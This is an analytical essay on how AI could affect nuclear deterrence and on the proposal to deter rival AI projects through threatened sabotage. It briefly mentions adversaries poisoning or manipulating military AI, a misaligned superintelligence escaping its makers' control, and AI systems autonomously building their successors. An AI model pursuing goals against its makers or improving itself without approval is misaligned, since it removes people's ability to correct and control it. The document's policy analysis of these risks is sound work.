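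The opposing argument is that faster machines leave people less time to correct mistakes. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), James Johnson tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making will probably increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, though he acknowledges that the debate is largely theoretical. Lonergan notes that speed can make a threatened punishment more credible by making it harder to thwart, but can also weaken assurance if nobody can stop the punishment in time.

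Both sides can be right about speed, because the effect depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes to respond to a missile warning and their staff need 12 to analyse it. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the leaders have 18 minutes to think instead of eight. But if military planners respond by demanding a decision within five minutes, so that the country can launch its own missiles before they are hit, the leaders have only three. A government is more likely to set such a deadline if it fears losing its weapons before it can launch them.

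Better warning may not help either if people trust it too much. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology for a time and stop looking for errors, a habit known as automation bias. Later, the technology may become better than its users believe. The hypothetical figures below show how misplaced trust can cancel out an improvement.

| | False alarms per century | Share that officers reject | False alarms passed on per century |
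|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, sceptical officers | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Better system, sceptical officers | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Better system, trusting officers | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Nuclear warning is especially hard for machine learning because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on and must use simulated ones, and because adversaries may try to deceive the system. In 2018 the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported that many experts worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of their paper, calls AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely. The greater danger, in their view, is that AI will encourage people to take catastrophic risks.

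Horowitz thinks the outcome will depend mainly on second-strike forces. A state that is confident it can retaliate has little reason to automate dangerously, while one that fears a disarming attack may accept the risk. It therefore matters whether AI can help an attacker find hidden nuclear weapons. His argument also suggests that weaker nuclear powers will be the most tempted to build something like Perimeter. There is still too little evidence about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems to test his argument.

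### Commitments to human control

Horowitz writes that the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The first three set out their position in a joint paper in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers reports that Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop.

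Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not among the four, and neither are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the State Department's 2023 political declaration on responsible military AI, but it covers military AI in general and is not binding.

The four governments give up little by making this promise. An automatic system might make their threats more believable, but even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter most attacks. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep control. But the promise is hard to verify because no government will let a rival inspect its command system. The United States could not have known from the outside whether Perimeter left the last step to a person.

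Human control of the launch decision also allows AI to be used earlier in the process. A president could decide personally and still be wrong if the warning came from a chatbot and nobody said so. In their paper, Britain, France and the United States partly address this by promising human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. To apply that promise, officials would need to know which parts of a report came from AI. In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, they found out only just before the boarding.

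Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Governments would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. A country could use the agreement to ask whether a rival's drone had acted on orders or malfunctioned, although it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

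## Whether AI can undo nuclear retaliation

A country that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack would no longer have to fear retaliation. Strategists call this a disarming, or "splendid", first strike. If AI made such a strike possible, it would support Karp's claim that the atomic age is ending much more strongly than drone swarms can.

Two leading scholars warned in 2006, before modern AI, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning seventeen years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, goes further and describes "superweapons" that advanced AI might produce. Some would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Others would give it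 a "strategic monopoly" by exposing every submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down any remaining missiles. The passage does not explain how these weapons would work.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the same possibilities in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and concluded that nuclear deterrence would probably survive. They explained their reasoning in a March 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying the defender's weapons before launch, blocking the launch order or intercepting the missiles in flight. AI could help with each, but the attacker needs near-perfect results and the defender has time to respond.

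### How reliable would an attack have to be?

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
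| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the earlier large-threat example, a 10% chance of retaliation was enough to deter. An attacker facing that threat would need the reliability in the last row and would still have to deal with the submarines.

This assumes that one surviving launcher is enough to deter, which not everyone accepts. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90% gains little. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a country that can limit its losses can threaten escalation more credibly. If they are right, AI could change the nuclear balance well before it made a perfect strike possible, because an attack that leaves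 five of 100 launchers raises *w* even if no sane leader would order it in peacetime.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. An attacker has to find every truck and hit them all at almost the same moment as the rest of the arsenal. AI can help with the search, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could learn what a launcher looks like from pictures of military parades.

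A mobile launcher can drive away while the attacker's missile is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes. Doubling either the speed or the delay quadruples the area. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a RAND model in which an attacker knows exactly where a launcher was when the missiles left. To cover the area the launcher could have reached, the attacker would still need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, from submarines ten minutes away. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work.

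The defender has cheap ways to make its mobile launchers harder to find and destroy. It can drive them faster, hang nets over roads and build decoys. At three warheads per target, destroying 100 launchers would take 300 warheads. Adding 300 convincing decoys would raise the total to 1,200, more than three-quarters of the 1,550 warheads that New START let each side deploy. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites that monitor the roads. Moving at night or under cloud will help less as radar satellites become more common, because radar works in both conditions.

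Since the most dangerous weapons have to be close to their targets, Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep them a minimum distance away. Such agreements would limit the threat without requiring anyone to inspect a rival's software.

### Detecting submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on low-frequency sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater.

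AI might pick out a submarine's faint traces by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites research showing that satellite radar can, in some conditions, detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lasers on satellites might find even a stationary submarine if it is less than 200 metres down and the weather is clear. He acknowledges that both methods would reveal a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

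Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could deploy enough drones, since most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. The defender can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers and guard the waters near its own coast. He cites Tom Stefanick, who has studied these moves and countermoves and thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. However, the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War shows that one side can fall behind for a while.

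If ten submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each, it would have a 60% chance of sinking them all. That is far better than its odds against 100 launchers, but a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Countries with few submarines are more exposed. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol and has no other nuclear forces of its own, so an attacker would have to find only one at sea.

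### Intercepting the missiles that survive

With missile defence, an attacker's first strike can be less thorough. If the attacker destroys 95% of the launchers and then intercepts 80% of the missiles fired by the rest, only 1% of the original force gets through. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to 37%, the same as in the 99% row of the table.

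Intercepting 80% would be very difficult. The system would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could help it tell warheads from decoys, but it would first have to learn from data on the opponent's decoys, and an opponent that expects to be watched can stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also turn to another means of delivery, as Russia is doing with its Poseidon underwater drone.

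### Attacking command and control

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire them. The independence assumption fails here because every launcher depends on the same order. Suppose the attacker still has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, but also a 10% chance of disabling the command system completely. The average number of launchers able to retaliate falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance that none can retaliate rises from 0.6% to 10.5%.

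An attacker's failures can also share a cause. For example, tracking software might give a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, but with a 10% risk that the defender has found a trick that fools it everywhere and cuts that chance to 50%. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of destroying any given launcher is still about 95%.

| | Average number able to retaliate | Chance that none can |
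|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10% chance that the command system fails | 4.5 | 10.5% |
| 10% chance that a trick fools the tracking software | 5.1 | 81% |

An average kill rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of retaliation. In the last row, the attacker will probably destroy every launcher, but there is a one-in-ten chance that about fifty will survive.

Both countries know the command system is a shared weakness, so they duplicate it. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to undo retaliation, and the hardest to assess. He thinks a cyberattack might delay an order long enough for other weapons to arrive. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network without appearing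 to start a war, so it would have to rely on a model of a secret system.

Cutting communications may also fail to prevent a launch. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to retaliate. They open it if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for the same situation.

### Hiding versus finding

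Experts at the 2017 workshops that informed Geist and Lohn's paper disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent researcher on AI-generated fakes, expected defenders to fool the tracking software, because small changes to an image can make a machine misclassify it.

Geist developed this second view in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), which argued that technologies of misdirection were winning against those of surveillance. It proposed "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deceptions. One idea, set out in War on the Rocks, was for an army to add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy's fake-detector would have no reliable examples of the real thing. *Superintelligence Strategy* borrows the phrase in its passage on superweapons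 and lists such a machine among the threats to deterrence. But a country could also use one to hide its launchers and so preserve deterrence.

Geist also co-wrote a RAND report on AI and future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), which treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report predicts that the fog of war will persist and may thicken. A hider's AI could coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. The finder has to combine data from many sensors into a single picture, a problem computer scientists classify as NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and more computing power doesn't guarantee an answer in time.

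This doesn't prove that hiders will win. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best possible route is also NP-hard. The difficulty matters more for a disarming strike, which has to be almost perfect, but Winter-Levy still hesitates to say that such problems would defeat extremely advanced AI. The report's other point, that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have, seems more secure.

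Fooling an AI can also be harder in the field than in a laboratory. A separate RAND study found that attacks designed to hide objects from image-recognition software usually require too much knowledge of the system to be practical, and that combining several kinds of sensor makes them harder still. Simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective, according to the study, which favours nets and dummy trucks over pixel patterns designed to confuse the software.

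### Would a large AI lead change the costs?

Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike isn't feasible today but thinks the obstacle is cost rather than physics. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, a rival can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to defend against them. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles.

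His figures support this less than he suggests. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defence wins clearly only at his hypothetical price of $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, it would also have to reduce production costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of production is office work too, and that some parts cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

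He also suggests that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one. Such warheads could work against silos, which don't move. Using them against trucks conflicts with the RAND model, in which the attacker needs large warheads because it can't know exactly where the target will be. To use small ones, the attacker would have to track the truck and steer the warhead until impact.

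The larger disagreement is over speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there might be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. Pimpale's projects would take time, and other countries could see most of them being built. But a breakthrough in analysing images that a country already collects might leave no visible trace, so the rival would not know to respond. Even then, a president would have to stake the country on an untested claim that the software had found everything. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had the bomb, even though it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation.

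### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Fear of a disarming strike can be destabilising whether or not the strike would work. Geist and Lohn wrote that a tracking system only has to seem capable to have that effect, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works.

Suppose a government in a crisis expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first, 70 if it strikes first itself and destroys some of the rival's weapons, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first then makes sense only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 70%. A government that trusts its submarines to survive will think the chance is far lower, because the rival would be destroyed in retaliation. A government that thinks AI has exposed its arsenal may not think the chance is so low, even if the rival's software couldn't find a single launcher. Any preparations it makes to fire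 will frighten the rival in turn.

Such fears also affect peacetime decisions. Besides taking more risks with automation, as Horowitz expects, a worried country might let junior officers order a launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Each step makes retaliation more certain and an accident more likely. Geist and Lohn saw signs of this in Russia, which once meant to rely on mobile missiles but seemed to have lost confidence that they would survive. It invested again in a heavy missile, Sarmat, whose silos probably couldn't survive an attack without their own defence system. This vulnerability puts pressure on Russian leaders to launch early.

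A false belief of this kind is hard to correct. A rival can count satellites and interceptors, but no government can prove that it lacks a program for finding submarines. A government may also not want to prove this, because a rival that doubts its own arsenal is easier to pressure in a crisis.

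## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

A government that fears what a rival's AI could do to its nuclear forces might try to stop the rival from building it. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that governments will do this, and argued that the threat of sabotage can help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

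Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival governments will recognise this in time.
3. They have the means to disable the project.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore not make a bid for dominance.

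The threatened responses form an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would treat as threats and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as preparation to seek dominance. Eventually they would allow inspections.

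Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the paper is both a forecast and a recommendation. Someone can accept the forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects and still reject the recommendation that they do so.

### Seven conditions

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assessed the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence that he drew from earlier scholarship. The table lists the conditions and his main doubts.

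| Condition | Doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line | General progress in AI may produce dangerous abilities that nobody aimed for |
| Others can monitor the red line | A foreign government has to judge software from a distance |
| The threatener can communicate the red line clearly | Progress comes in small steps |
| The threatener's capability is credible | Sabotage would probably only delay a project |
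| The threatener's will is credible | Open attacks could start a war |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | The prize may be world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead leaders to take unusual risks |

Abecassis objects that MAIM would act too late. MIRI does not object to force itself, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium on frontier AI that participating countries would enforce by air strike if necessary. Abecassis's list also leaves out assurance, although he suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

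### Would superintelligence threaten every rival?

If AI can't prevent nuclear retaliation, a state with superintelligence may still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney give two more reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Capabilities may keep improving without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead, and a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. Delaney adds that conquest might be possible but not worth the damage, for example if a few nuclear weapons survived.

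Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their main reply concerns an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of building their successors. A small lead could then grow quickly. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's research becomes ten times faster. In the next six months, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The laggard can avoid falling that far behind by automating its own research soon afterwards or stealing the results, so the size of the gap depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

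In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. He also expects that scientific discoveries will still need testing and that factories will still need time to make new products. If he is right, no single moment will give one country absolute power.

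The danger of losing control of an AI does not depend on which country is ahead. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could harm China as much as the United States even if China were only a week behind in building its own. But a government that took this danger seriously would have less reason to build such a system, so its rivals would have less need to deter it. Deterrence is hardest when a government expects to keep control of its system and its rivals expect it to fail.

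### Would rivals recognise the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will have enough foresight to follow the logic of MAIM. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity. Before leaders would see it as grounds for firing missiles at a data centre, they would have to be very confident that an unfamiliar technology was about to decide the balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology are already part of the security services' job. They also argue that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both points are reasonable, but an agency can know a lot about a foreign laboratory without knowing how its next model will affect world politics. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead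 to superintelligence. If those sceptics are wrong, China could be taken by surprise however good its spies are. Mazarr similarly writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no expectation of a sudden strategic defeat.

A government that believes a rival's AI project could become dangerous still has to be able to tell when it has. Jason Ross Arnold identifies several obstacles to this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Work spread over many laboratories is also harder to watch, and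 a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Spying can also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology too.

Arnold distinguishes two errors. A state may miss a real bid for dominance, or it may attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service that needs many advanced chips. The second error could be common even with good intelligence. If one in 20 large AI projects were a bid for dominance, and a spy agency correctly flagged 90% of those but also flagged 10% of the others, then out of 1,000 projects it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. About two-thirds of the projects flagged for sabotage would be harmless.

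Nuclear inspectors have had an easier task because they could use physical tests, and nobody has a comparable test for what an AI model will be able to do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe one such nuclear test in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from the outside, but a 1987 American-Soviet treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

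Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat works only if the threatening state can see when a rival crosses the red line, and it needs the inspections to see that. A state could avoid this problem by making a different threat until it gets the inspections, but this would be blackmail over a project that might be harmless. The problem is also partly avoidable because a state needs only enough information to make cheating risky. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a first agreement could cover them and later ones could go further.

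Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. If governments would attack threatening projects anyway, agreed procedures can only help, but it is far from certain that they would. Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Governments may not have been worried enough yet. But if most would never attack a rival's laboratory on their own initiative, a doctrine of preparing for such attacks could create the danger it is meant to manage.

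### Could sabotage stop a project?

Frontier AI is currently vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Reducing these vulnerabilities would take money and time that a competitor could spend on research.

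Damaging an AI project is easier than ending it, because developers can return to a saved version of a model, repair or replace buildings, and move work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is spread among more sites and owners than those centrifuges were, and its operators could disconnect it once they noticed an attack. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

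Abecassis has also watched players in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides usually kept making progress, but more slowly, and he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The outcomes also depend on what the games' designers and referees think sabotage can achieve, so they are better evidence of informed opinion than of what would happen.

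### How often would sabotage have to succeed?

MAIM relies first on denial. Suppose that a project would be worth *G* if it succeeded and costs *K* whether it succeeds or not. If sabotage ends it with probability *s*, the state expects to gain (1 − *s*) × *G* − *K*. A risk-neutral state abandons the project only if this is below zero, which means

***s* > 1 − *K* / *G***

If *G* is ten times *K*, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time.

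Now suppose that sabotage only delays the project, which keeps a fraction *d* of its value. The condition becomes

***s* > (1 − *K* / *G*) / (1 − *d*)**

| Value of the project as a multiple of its cost | Required *s* if sabotage ends it | If delay leaves 5% of its value | If delay leaves half of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 21% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | out of reach |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | out of reach |
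| 100 | 99% | out of reach | out of reach |

In the cases marked "out of reach" in the table, even the certainty of sabotage would not deter the state, because the delayed project would still be worth at least what it cost. This illustrates MIRI's objection that a state hoping for world dominance will probably accept a delay.

The value a delay destroys depends on the leader's head start. If nearly all of *G* comes from being far ahead of everyone else, a six-month delay could destroy most of the value of a four-month lead but little of the value of a three-year one. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months, which makes sense for a close race. But the saboteur must keep its own project going during the delay. If both countries sabotage each other equally, as in the tabletop exercises, the leader keeps its lead.

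Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original paper, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what successful sabotage would have taken from it, so it might as well continue and hope to escape. In the inequality, *K* is then almost zero, and the threat deters only if sabotage is certain.

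A project that has barely begun still has most of its costs ahead, so *K* is not zero. *K* falls as the project proceeds, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. If *G* is 10 and the full cost is 1, the required probability is 90% at the start. Once 80% of the money has been spent, the remaining cost is 0.2 and the required probability rises to 98%. Denial becomes harder as a project approaches completion, which is also when rivals are most likely to be sure that it is dangerous.

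Threatening wider attacks, higher on the escalation ladder, could make up for weak sabotage by adding punishment. If sabotage has a 50% chance of ending the project in the example, the project is still worth 4 to the state (half of 10, minus the cost of 1). A 20% chance of wider attacks that would do 20 in damage to the state cancels out this value. The threat then works only because war is possible, and it loses the main advantage of denial, which is that it tends to be less likely to escalate.

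Leaders may also be more cautious than the inequality assumes. Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter a risk-averse government even when the expected value favours the gamble. Fear can have the opposite effect if a government expects its rival to continue after it stops, because it then compares the project with being dominated rather than with a payoff of zero. In the example, if the government counts being dominated as a loss of 1 or more, no chance of sabotage is high enough to deter it.

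Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat would make the riskiest kinds of research less attractive and force the state to spend money on protection instead of development. If the state ignored every warning, other governments would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing and observing a race is less than the original claim promised, which was that no power would dare to bid for dominance.

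### Would a state carry out the threat?

A state can deter an attack on its AI project by threatening retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could add to their doubts about attacking by publicly promising severe retaliation for any sabotage.

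Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state sabotaging a rival's bid for total dominance is acting in self-defence, and that the bid itself could count as an act of war. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider both whether sabotage was justified and whether the United States would see it that way and limit its response.

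The escalation ladder partly addresses this problem. A state can begin with small steps that show it is serious without risking everything at once. Delaney thinks this could help China, whose many past "final warnings" have led Americans to expect bluffs. But small steps also give the target time to move and protect its equipment, so escalating slowly may make later attacks less effective.

Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument, with the United States ahead and China threatening sabotage:

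- There is a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, but his second estimate already includes such a delay. By his own definitions, the chance of a six-month delay is about 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. These are one analyst's judgements, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them, which is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not give way.

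### Does the victim need to know who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney list attribution among the features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need attribution, because a government that expects someone to sabotage its project has less reason to start it, no matter who the saboteur is.

This is correct for pure denial, just as a lock can put off a burglar who doesn't know who fitted it. It is less convincing for the rest of the proposal, because Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, if other communication fails, a state can use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to realise that sabotage, not a technical fault, caused the failure, and know whose objections it has to satisfy. A covert attack may therefore slow a project without sending any message. The victim may also blame and punish the wrong country.

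### Does gradual automation leave a line to cross?

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an intelligence recursion as the main red line, and they distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. They think a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI by themselves would clearly justify sabotage.

MIRI objects that this line is too close to the danger, because rivals might have no time to respond if recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years. A state could also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

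This problem became more concrete in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

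By their own accounts, neither company has crossed the proposed line. But AI's share of the work is rising without an obvious jump. If it reaches 95%, a rival will have to decide whether the 5% that humans still do matters.

A simple calculation suggests that it might matter a great deal. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest. Research then becomes 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast, a relationship computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

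| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These speeds are upper limits, because AI takes time too and experiments need scarce computing power. The work Claude leads is also not the same as work done without people. Still, the calculation shows how gradual automation could produce a fairly sudden acceleration. Going from 90% to 99% would increase the speed far more than going from 17% to 26%, although both are increases of nine percentage points. At the average pace of Anthropic's measure between February and August, an increase of that size takes about two months. Full automation may therefore be a meaningful threshold that outsiders would struggle to notice in time.

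For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers at leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on whether red lines would help, and almost all preferred measures to increase transparency. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". For example, "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to check, and replacing it with a test score would make checking easy but might not measure the danger. Another participant worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

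The researchers invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before the companies published their 2026 figures. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This bears directly on MAIM because a foreign government would find it harder to judge those systems.

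Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They add that laws influence behaviour despite using vague words such as "reasonable". The power grid is a weak example, because attackers may have held back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. The legal comparison omits the courts, which decide what "reasonable" means in a particular case. No court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether a laboratory had become too autonomous.

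Governments can still draw a line on a gradual scale, as they do with speed limits. One possible line is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, a principle in an international statement from Beijing that Field and colleagues cite. This rule is easy to communicate, but a company could comply by having one employee approve everything the AI proposed. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would be harder to evade in this way, but a rival would have to trust the company's own measurements. Anthropic now publishes its figure voluntarily, but if a high figure could lead to sabotage, a company would have good reason to stop publishing it or to define "leads" more narrowly.

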